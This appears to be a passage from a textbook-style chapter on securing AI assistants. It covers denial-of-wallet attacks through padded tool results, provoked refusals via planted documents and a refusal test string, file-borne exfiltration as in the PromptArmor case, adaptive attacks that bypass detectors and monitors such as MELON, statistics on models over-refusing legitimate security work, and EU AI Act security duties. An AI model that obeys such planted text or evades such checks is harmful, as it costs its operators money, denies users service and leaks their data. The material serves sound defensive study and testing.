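Most agents keep earlier tool results in the context, and the provider charges for the whole context each time the agent calls the model. If the context starts with $P$ tokens and each result adds $T$, then $N$ calls process

$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling a long task roughly quadruples its cost.

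In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how far a dishonest tool can exploit this. Their tool returned plausible results padded with useless text and hinted that the agent should make another call. They ran 243 sessions, some of them harmless, on six families of models. Prices were available for 69 attacked sessions, which cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. The nine harmless sessions with prices cost 1.4 cents on average and 2.5 cents at most.

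The most striking figure is that one session processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. That ratio exaggerates the danger because the sessions opened with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. The average costs of attacked and harmless sessions, which differ by a factor of about 59, are a better guide, though the comparison includes only nine harmless sessions and the models, such as GPT-4o, are old. Some attacks also failed on their own. Llama 3.3 ended all nine runs of the simplest version within two turns, while versions that started with small, harmless-looking results lasted longer.

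### What one email could cost the company

Suppose the stranger sends all 1,000 employees an email that refers to a report on his website. Each page of the report contains 2,000 tokens and points to the next. When an employee asks what came in overnight, the assistant follows the pages. The table assumes a starting context of 5,000 tokens and a price of $3 per million input tokens, and leaves out the cost of the answers. An ordinary request takes four calls, with tool results of 500 tokens.

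| Request | Model calls | Input tokens | Cost per request | Cost for 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 23,000 | $0.07 | $69 |
| With the email | 10 | 140,000 | $0.42 | $420 |
| With the email | 20 | 480,000 | $1.44 | $1,440 |
| With the email | 40 | 1,760,000 | $5.28 | $5,280 |

At 40 calls, the email multiplies the cost by about 77. Many providers charge less for text they have just processed, which would lower the figures, but an email that stays in the inbox could cause the same expense again the next morning. Researchers call this a denial-of-wallet attack. If the company's assistants share a budget of $5,000 a month, the email would use it up in one morning and every assistant would stop.

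A thief with stolen access keys can run up a bill more directly, as the attacker in the LiteLLM case apparently intended.

### Provoked refusals

Attackers can also use a system's safety filters and safety training to stop it from working, since text that looks dangerous can make it refuse a legitimate request. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed this with text hidden in a user's settings. The user's software added the text to every request, so the filter misjudged the requests as unsafe and the system refused them.

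In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provoked refusals through a document in an assistant's search index. The document describes the subject of the question as legally restricted or dangerous, without giving any instructions, and the model then declines to discuss it. For example, an email might claim that a court has forbidden anyone to disclose the company's pay scales. If the assistant retrieves that email when Ana asks about the scales, it may refuse to explain a policy that every employee is allowed to read.

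The researchers took 200 questions from each of three public collections and wrote one document per question. They refined each document on their own test system, without access to the target systems, and then tried it on nine models. They excluded questions that a model could not answer without the attack. After a detector for injected instructions had screened the new documents, the attack still succeeded for 62.1% of the questions on average, compared with an average of 37.1% for the best earlier attack in each setting.

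Documents refined on the small model Llama 3 8B to trigger refusals stopped OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of the questions in one collection. Developers train their models to refuse similar things, so an attacker can refine a document on one model and use it against another.

None of the defences they tested worked reliably. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-5.2 failed to answer under attack.

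| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question before the search | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Detector for injected instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Plausibility check on new documents | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news classifier on new documents | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The detector sometimes made matters slightly worse, probably because it removed genuine passages and left the planted one. Li and colleagues counted every failure to answer as a refusal, so some of the attack's apparent successes may be cases where the model sensibly reported that its sources conflicted. The attacker has to guess the question and get a document into the index, as with PoisonedRAG.

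### An agent that stopped at one web page

Anthropic used to document a test string that made Claude end a conversation immediately, so that developers could check how their software handled a refusal. *The Refusal String Attack* (March 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, reported that someone had put this string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. The agent's session ended each time its scheduled run fetched the page. Anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit such a page, so the attacker needed no technical access.

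This was a small outage, and the blog post is the only account of it, but the mechanism has independent support. *Blocking Claude* reports that Claude ended conversations in which it read test pages containing the text, though it often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the new version. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Anthropic had removed the behaviour by May 2026.

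The agent remained vulnerable because each new run returned to the same page. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to detect a refusal and retry the request on another model, and Anthropic's sample code clears the conversation after a refusal. Clearing it does not help if the next run reads the same text. The software around the agent should also record which document came just before the failure, set it aside and continue with the rest of the job.

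### Limits on work

*MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, recommends quotas for each session and user, strict timeouts for tools, and monitoring for repetitive calls. The company would need several of these together:

- **Budgets.** With a cap of 25 cents per request, the stranger's email could cost about $250 across 1,000 employees instead of $5,280. If the company capped only Ana's daily spending, the email could use up her allowance and leave her without an assistant until the next day. A cap on each task costs her one summary.
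- **Timeouts.** A website that never finishes sending a page can keep an assistant waiting, so the software should abandon the page after a fixed time.
- **Queues.** If the system takes one request from each user in turn, thirty pointless requests from Ana's assistant delay Ben by only one request.
- **Fallback models.** When the main model is overloaded, a cheaper one can answer simple questions.

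Fallback models can weaken integrity, because a cheaper model may be less resistant to prompt injection. GPT-6 Sol, for example, is less resistant than GPT-6 Astra. If a company switched from Astra to Sol under load, an attacker who knew this could flood the system and then send an injection. The fallback should therefore have fewer permissions than the main model.

Zhang and colleagues tested limits on context size, growth per call, number of calls and total spending, which software outside the model checked before each new call. The limits stopped all 41 attacks replayed from recordings, but those attacks could not adapt to the limits. The researchers also simulated seven attacks designed around the limits. The most expensive reached 10.5 cents against a spending limit of 10 cents, so an attacker can use up the allowance but not much more.

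Strict limits also stop legitimate work. A fixed cap on successive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, agents completed 13 of 24 tasks with a fixed limit of 10 cents, and 22 of 24 when the software released up to 6 cents more after verifying progress. The software ignored the model's own reports of progress, since an attacker might influence them. The average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents.

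Shortening the history also helps. When software replaced old tool results with brief summaries, agents still completed 10 or 11 of 12 tasks that required earlier results, depending on the provider. When it deleted them instead, agents completed only 2. Few developers seem to use such safeguards. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of tool-server code and found signs of any of the four limits in only 71.

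### When a check fails

Filters that refuse too readily deny service even when nobody is attacking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised network-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the time. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. Developers can tune a filter until it rarely refuses legitimate requests, but a low refusal rate on those requests does not show how easily an attacker can provoke a refusal. They also need to test the filter on harmless requests that arrive with planted, alarming text.

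Criminals and spies have started to exploit AI refusals. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code. ESET does not report that the trick worked. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) found that the best techniques for misleading AI analysis of malware succeeded in about 35% of test runs.

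The company has to decide what its mail system does when such a scanner refuses a file. If the system delivers the file anyway, the attacker gets malware past the check, which threatens integrity and confidentiality. If the system blocks every refused file and a careless rule also pauses all mail after a refusal, a stranger can stop Ben's real invoices by sending a fake one with a similar comment.

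If an AI model refuses to analyse a file, the check should count as unfinished. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*, a Japanese report on the case, relays ESET's advice to check further when a model gives no answer and never to let one model decide alone whether code is safe. The mail system could hold the file, scan it with conventional software and deliver everything else. Human reviewers also have limited capacity, and ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering agents towards actions that need human review.

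The same conflict affects the label-based monitor. It blocks messages once the assistant has read untrusted mail, so any stranger can disable Ana's messaging tool by sending her an email. Ana then needs another way to do her work, such as an ordinary mail program, so that the company can keep running without weakening the check.

### Degrading safely

A system degrades safely if it gives up its most dangerous functions first and keeps the useful ones that remain trustworthy. The company could define four modes in advance:

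| Mode | What the assistant can do | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Search, summarise and send messages | No sign of trouble |
| Approval | The same, but a person approves every message | Unusual spending or tool calls |
| Read-only | Search and summarise, with no messages, changes to records or outgoing web requests | A suspected injection |
| Model off | Nothing; staff use ordinary search with their usual permissions | A suspected backdoor, or a failure at the provider |

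Read-only mode has to block outgoing web requests because they can carry data out, as in the EchoLeak attack. Software outside the model should change the mode, since a hijacked model might not do it.

Attackers can exploit the switch to read-only mode. If one suspicious email put the whole company into that mode, an attacker could keep it there by sending one email a day. The software should therefore restrict the affected session first, then the user, and the whole company only if the problem spreads.

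### Recovering and restoring trust

If someone has hijacked Ben's assistant, the company could proceed in this order:

1. Withdraw the assistant's credentials and stop its running tasks. It also has to revoke and replace every key the assistant could read, which LiteLLM failed to do with its exposed key.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the current state before changing anything, so that investigators can find out how the attack began.
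3. Restore the search index and the assistant's stored notes from before the attack. If the email arrived on 3 March, the company needs a copy from 2 March or earlier.
4. Add later documents again after checking them. Otherwise, the next automatic update will put the stranger's email back into the index.
5. Restore an earlier model only if the model itself is suspect. An older model may resist injection less well than the current one.

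The hardest decision is when to trust the assistant again. Running the same attack once on a repaired copy proves little, because models do not behave the same way every time. Suppose the email originally worked in one attempt out of 20. Even if the repair did nothing, 20 new attempts would all fail with a probability of

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

The company would need 90 failed attempts in a row to push that probability below 1%. It would also need to find out how the attacker got in and close that route. Ben's assistant can then return to read-only mode, and later to sending messages with his approval. Someone other than Ben should make the final decision to restore its full permissions, because he has the most to gain from getting his assistant back quickly.

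## Testing against an attacker who adapts

If a repaired copy of Ben's assistant resists the stranger's email 90 times in a row, the company knows only that this email has probably stopped working, and the stranger can write another. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or tunes against the particular defence under test. A test without adaptive attacks measures only how well a defence handles existing attacks.

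### Setting up a test

Suppose the company buys a detector that screens incoming mail for hidden instructions, and wants to know whether it protects Ana's salary. A sound test has six parts:

1. **Threat model.** The attacker can email any employee but has no login. The testers assume he knows how the detector works, since he could buy the same product.
2. **Protected asset.** Here it is the bank account number in Ana's pay record.
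3. **Success criterion.** An attack succeeds if a program finds a different account number in the test database afterwards.
4. **Budget.** The testers get, say, 200 emails per scenario and two weeks.
5. **Attacks designed for this defence.** The testers study which emails the detector stops and rewrite them until some get through.
6. **Check on usefulness.** The assistant also does ordinary tasks with the detector switched on, both with and without attacks in the mail.

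The success criterion needs care, because a model may reject an obvious theft and still follow hidden instructions that look harmless. For this reason, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) counted an attack as successful if it made an agent take a harmless action that the user had not requested. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutor and the attacker wants the agent to record someone's vital signs. Harmless steps can also add up to damage. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

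A low attack success rate can also mean that the model isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, checked for this by giving the model the attacker's goal 50 times as an ordinary user request. If the model never completes the task even then, its failure to do so under attack is little evidence that it is secure.

The check on usefulness catches systems that are safe because they do nothing. *Conartist* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, reports that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 41.67% of its tasks overall and none under two simple kinds of attack. An assistant like that would not change Ana's account number, but any stranger could stop it from working by sending an email.

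### Twelve broken defences

The best-known adaptive test of defences for language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked twelve published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to produce material its developer has forbidden. Most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero, but the researchers bypassed most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

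The researchers used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient-based.** This adapts the gradient attacks on images to text, where they are unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes attacks, and training rewards it for those that work.
- **Search.** A language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attacks and keeps the best versions.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online to get past the defences.

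All four work in a loop in which the attacker tries some texts, sees how close each came to the goal and uses the results to write the next ones. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack can also fool a model used to judge whether it succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
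|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
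| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

The MELON result is a good reason to assume that the attacker knows a defense's design. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from hidden instructions. The search attack often got past this check by chance, and it almost always succeeded once the attack-writing model had a description of MELON.

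The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on its own benchmark. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that takes an expert a week to break may still deter a thief who would spend only an afternoon on it. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they reject the idea that a defence is secure because breaking it takes a few days of computing. Breaking a defence also gets easier after the first success, since other people can copy an attack that works.

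None of the twelve defenses was a reference monitor like CaMeL or Progent. The adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues is the closest counterpart for that kind of defense.

### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

A fixed list of test attacks contains ones that worked on earlier models. Defence developers often train on these attacks or similar ones, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises familiar examples. That is still useful in most applications of machine learning, but less so in security, where attackers look for attacks the defence may not recognise.

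*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the gap for agents that browse the web. It attacked seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with an existing injection and then with versions adapted to the agent's responses, up to 64 attempts in all. For four of the models behind the agents, the table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Existing attack, one attempt | Adapted attack, up to 64 attempts |
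|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Sonnet 5 looks like the weakest of the four models on the fixed attacks, and the other three look about equal. On the adaptive attacks, Sonnet 5 looks the strongest, and the other three differ by up to 30 points. Only a small part of the increase in attack success comes from making more attempts. A fixed attack with a 0.59% success rate, repeated 64 times, would succeed on at most 32% of tasks, while the adaptive attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded on 95%.

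Success also depends on the attacker's goal. Adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where they only had to change the agent's answer, but on 7.90% of tasks where they had to change something in an application. The lower figure is the relevant one for Ana's pay record.

An adaptive attacker rewarded only for success tends to settle on a few techniques and leave the rest untested. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measure coverage, the share of known techniques that produced at least one successful attack. On AgentDojo, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 84.1% of the scenarios for the open model Qwen3.6-35B, succeeding with 21 of 34 techniques. AutoPI, which tries every technique in turn, broke only 42.9% of the scenarios but succeeded with 31 techniques.

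Tests should cover many attack techniques because a neglected one may work. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to one type of technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique but had not exploited it fully.

AutoPI draws its attacks from the same list of techniques used to measure coverage, so the coverage measure favours it. Its developers also compared the attacks using a measure of variety that does not depend on the list. By that measure, AutoPI led on the harder scenarios, but a rival equalled or beat it over the full set of scenarios. The case for measuring coverage is therefore stronger than the case that AutoPI is the best way to achieve it.

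### The strength of the attacker

In the same study, the fixed attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, and the best adaptive attackers broke 6, even with more than 500 attempts per scenario. Haiku 5.5 may be hard to attack, but Qwen3.6-35B, which wrote AutoPI's attacks, is far from the strongest model available, and a stronger one might have broken more scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, found that the strength of the attacking model matters a great deal. Their attacker is a group of agents that works roughly like this:

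1. The software divides the agents into teams and gives each team a strategy to start from.
2. Each agent writes an injection, tries it and sees a score for how close it came.
3. The agents post notes for their own team and can read summaries of the other teams' notes.
4. They can also look up the best attempts so far and build on them.
5. The search ends when an attack succeeds completely or the budget runs out.

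Every model in the study became less resistant as the attacking models became more capable. A good result in an adaptive test can therefore go out of date even if the defended system stays the same, because attackers can switch to a better model as soon as one comes out.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 with a reasoning phase had withstood every attack by the automated attacker Shade while operating a computer screen. A test in which every attack fails cannot measure progress, so Anthropic got a stronger version of Shade for its February 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.6. Against the same Opus 4.5 without safeguards, the stronger version succeeded 28.0% of the time with a single attempt and reached 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts.

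### What repeated attempts add

On Opus 4.5, success rates rose more slowly with repeated attempts than $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula for $k$ independent attempts with success rate $p$, predicts. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a screen shows the same pattern. Shade had a 17.8% success rate on one attempt, without safeguards, so the formula predicts, for ten attempts,

$$1-(1-0.178)^{10} \approx 86\%$$

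and almost 100% for 200. The measured figure for 200 attempts was 78.6%, lower than the prediction for ten.

The most likely reason is again that some goals are much harder to reach than others. All the 200-attempt results in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, so Anthropic probably used 14 goals. In that case, Shade reached 11 of them and never reached the other three. The table shows three ways the difficulty could vary, all with the same average success rate for one attempt.

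| Assumed difficulty of the 14 goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 17.8% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| Three impossible, eleven with a 22.7% chance per attempt | 17.8% | 73% | 78.6% |
| Three impossible, two with 95%, nine with 6.6% | 17.8% | 46% | 78.6% |

Both patterns with three impossible goals fit Anthropic's published figures, but they differ by 27 points after ten attempts. A company that expects most criminals to give up early needs the ten-attempt figure as well.

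In *AgentRedBench* (2026), attacks were less likely to succeed on the second attempt than on the first. The study attacked eight models in 215 scenarios each, for 1,720 combinations, with up to five attempts per combination. Attacks succeeded in 1,017 combinations, and 64.8% of those successes came on the first attempt. The first attempt therefore worked in about 38% of all combinations. The second worked in only about 16% of the rest, because attacks on the easy cases had already succeeded. Some models were also much easier to attack than others, which added to the effect.

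In a pilot run for the same study, 15 scenarios needed a second or third attempt. In 60% of them, the attacker switched to a substantially new cover story and approach. In another 27%, the attacker only reworded a text that could not have worked, and in the remaining 13%, the agent never read the text. The number of attempts is not very informative unless testers also record whether each attack reached the model.

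*SIR* (2026) instead counts how many attempts an attacker needs to get a first success. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, an older method needed 4.3 attempts on average and the new one needed 2.7. These averages exclude tasks that withstood all ten attempts, so they describe only how quickly attacks succeed on the remaining tasks and should always appear next to the success rate.

The number of attempts the company should plan for depends on what the attacker can see. In most of these tests, he learns after each attempt what the agent did. A stranger who emails Ana normally sees nothing unless the attack works, and every failed email gives someone a chance to notice him. Anthropic also expects lower rates in practice because its test used simplified situations and attacks that the model could always find. But a stranger who buys the same assistant can practise on his own copy, watch every response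 and send Ana only the version that works. The figure for 200 attempts is the better guide to that attacker's chance of success.

### What zero successes show

A test in which every attack fails still leaves room for a success rate above zero. Anthropic reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser environments with auto mode on. If attacks worked in a share $p$ of all such environments, and the 129 were an independent sample, the chance of seeing no success would be $(1-p)^{129}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence:

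$$(1-p)^{129} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 2.3\%$$

For a quick estimate, divide 3 by the number of trials.

| Independent trials, all without a success | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 389 | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Counting environments rather than the ten attempts in each makes the bound more cautious, sometimes by a lot. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 as a programming agent, Shade had 200 attempts at each goal and never succeeded. Results for other models are multiples of one fortieth, so there were probably 40 goals, or 8,000 attempts in all. The cautious bound, which counts only the goals, is still 7.2% for a new programming task.

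In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and based each reported rate on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which could come from as few as 22 to 32 environments. The reported rates with improved safeguards, such as 2.0% for Sonnet 4 and 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5, are too close to show that one model is safer.

Small counts can also make a defence look worse than it is. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with Anthropic's older browser safeguards and in three (0.77%) with the updated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The updated safeguards raised a fifteenth as many false alarms in real use, so they may well be the better choice.

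The calculation is valid only if the test environments resemble those where people will use the system. It also covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. Opus 4.5's score of zero was correct for the original Shade, but no confidence bound calculated from it could have predicted how the stronger version would do.

### Kinds of test

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
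|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | How often a known method works, repeatably and for many versions of a system | What a stronger or more inventive attacker would find |
| Human red team, people whom an organisation asks to attack its system | That skilled people can get in, and how | Whether other people, or the same people with more time, would find more |
| Public competition | How several models compare when many people attack them | What happens after the prizes end, or outside the rules |
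| Penetration test of the whole system | Whether testers can get all the way from outside to the protected asset | Other routes, and the effect of later changes |
| Formal proof | That no input can break a stated rule, under stated assumptions | Anything that the rule or the assumptions leave out |

Like audits of differential privacy, the first four kinds of test can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it is sound.

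**People and automated attackers.** In 2025, people still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did, although a simple program usually finds better attacks on image classifiers than a person could. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants in the competition together succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the people because it pools hundreds of them, but they had only limited information about the defences.

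The balance between human and automated attackers may have shifted since then. OpenAI had GPT-Red write new attacks for scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, compared it with human attackers and now calls it the state of the art. Kurakin and colleagues write that human red-teaming in the Arena is close to saturation, because recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time. But that figure comes from another fixed list, made up of attacks that people wrote for earlier models, so it does not show what the same people could do to a new model.

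The strongest automated attackers are hard for outsiders to check. Kurakin and colleagues say most developers of these attackers keep the code and models private to prevent misuse. More adaptive attackers are public and reproducible than the one they count, since Damianakis and Psounis ran three others and have published their own. The large developers' best attackers are still unavailable, so a small company cannot repeat the tests its provider relies on.

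In a **penetration test**, specialists attack the company's actual installation with the company's permission. They use test accounts and agree beforehand on what they may touch. They might send Ana an email containing instructions for the assistant, get it past the detector, and then look for an address the assistant can send data to. If they succeed, they document each step, the company fixes what it can, and the specialists try again.

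Testing a whole system can reveal weaknesses that tests of its parts miss. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, the security company PromptArmor put a file with hidden instructions into a folder the agent could read. According to VentureBeat, the agent then sent confidential files out through an Anthropic address that its sandbox allowed. The attack also worked with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. It relied on both the model following instructions in a file and the sandbox allowing that address, so testing either one alone would have missed part of the weakness.

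Formal proof works best on small parts with precise rules. The company's engineers could prove that its monitor never lets the assistant send a message in a session marked as untrusted. The proof would cover every possible email, including those from future attackers. It would not protect against a wrong label or a tool that bypassed the monitor. Engineers also cannot yet write a precise rule for what makes a summary fair, so they cannot prove that the assistant will not mislead Ana.

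The company could run automated attacks whenever its provider changes the model, since repeating them takes little effort. A penetration test makes sense before launch and after any large change, such as a new tool. Proving the permission check and the monitor correct is worth the effort, because they have to work even when the model fails.

### Tests by the developer

Most published figures on attacks against commercial models come from the companies that sell them. Developers are well placed to run these tests because they can attack a model before its release, switch safeguards off to see what each one adds, and fix what they find. Anthropic switched to a stronger attacker that made its own results look much worse, which is a reason to trust its figures more. Google DeepMind likewise published attacks that worked on its own Gemini models, although it had switched off protections outside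 the model. The same study found very low resistance in several competitors' open-weight models, and an outsider should repeat that comparison.

The developer also chooses the test and may make mistakes that outsiders cannot see. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair the software used to test it. The company acknowledges that a model with harmful aims could exploit such access, but saw no sign of this. A more ordinary risk is a programming error that makes attacks look unsuccessful. Testers can look for such errors by checking that known attacks still succeed against an old, unprotected model.

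An external test reduces these problems but can be harder to interpret. Gray Swan does not give Anthropic access to the scenarios in one of its benchmarks, so Anthropic cannot train on them. Opus 4.6 did worse on this benchmark with a reasoning phase than without one (attacks succeeded within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time, against 14.8%), and Anthropic could not find out why. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so the difference may be chance.

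Outside testers can have their own interests. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single requests and with longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single request | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
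| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Cisco, which sells protection that runs outside the model, concludes that companies need it. Its results still support the narrower point that single requests do not predict how a model holds up in a conversation, since GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 4.6 on single requests and worse in conversations. Cisco calls the attacks prompt injection, but its examples include personas and requests split over several turns, which are mostly tactics of a dishonest user. The results are therefore better evidence about what Ana could get out of the assistant than about what a stranger could do with one email.

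VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for success rates by type of agent and by number of attempts. The company should also ask who wrote the attacks, whether the attackers could adapt to the safeguards that its own staff will use, and how much ordinary work the assistant completed with those safeguards on.

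## Security duties in law and standards

Laws and standards can oblige a provider to test its AI assistant and keep the evidence, even if it declines to tell customers how it ran the tests. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets specific security duties for AI systems. American guidance is voluntary for most private companies, but federal agencies have to apply much of it.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

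The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its purpose, such as biometric identification, law enforcement or employment.

Summarising Ana's email is not on the list, but the company's assistant would probably become high-risk if Ben used it to screen job applications. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) gives CV review, candidate ranking and performance assessment as typical examples. It adds that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, because the system's actual influence is what matters. The classification therefore depends on purpose, not exposure to attack. Article 15 may not cover an assistant that could send the whole payroll to a stranger, even though it covers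 a program that only ranks CVs. EU data protection law still protects the payroll, because it requires appropriate security for personal data.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. According to European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the legal text, the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of attack or weakness:

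| In Article 15 | Example at the company |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A contractor slips bad examples into the fine-tuning set |
| Model poisoning | The company downloads a model with a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant submits a document built to mislead the model |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts a disciplinary letter from a fine-tuned model |
| Model flaws | The model accepts a forged label as a message from its developer |

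This list does not name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits the description of inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and the general duty to resist outside manipulation covers it in any case. The position is less clear if Ana talks the assistant into revealing Carla's salary, because she is a legitimate user who exceeds her permissions, and a provider could argue that she is not an unauthorised third party.

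The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires it to state the level of cybersecurity for which the system was tested. Accuracy has familiar measures, such as the share of correct answers, but cybersecurity has no standard measure. One provider might report an attack success rate after 200 adaptive attempts, while another might write that it followed good practice.

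### The new dates

Article 15 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed it. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the delay for those uses as 16 months and the amendment's number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
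| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a change |

Parliament and Council attributed the delay to technical standards arriving late, along with the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance. The rule for existing systems could discourage companies from making them safer. If the company starts using its CV screener in November 2027, it can avoid the duties as long as it leaves the design alone. A safer redesign, such as separating the part that reads CVs from the part that ranks them, might count as a significant change and make the duties apply.

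### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight and training token, which puts the largest model in the 250-document poisoning study at

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (260 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

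operations, about 500 times below the threshold. Only the biggest developers reach it.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by running and documenting adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, which in practice means guarding the weights against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The 2026 amendment did not postpone the duties for new models.

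The adversarial tests in Article 55 are meant to find large-scale dangers, such as help with serious cyberattacks. A developer could arguably pass them without measuring how often an email can steer an assistant. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that complies with Article 55 is a safe basis for a system that must comply with Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles.

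### How "appropriate" becomes something to check

No assessor can measure whether security is "appropriate", so the Act relies on harmonised standards, which work roughly like this:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a technical standard for part of the Act.
2. A committee drafts it, and national standards bodies collect comments in a public enquiry.
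3. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if it is satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, as European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
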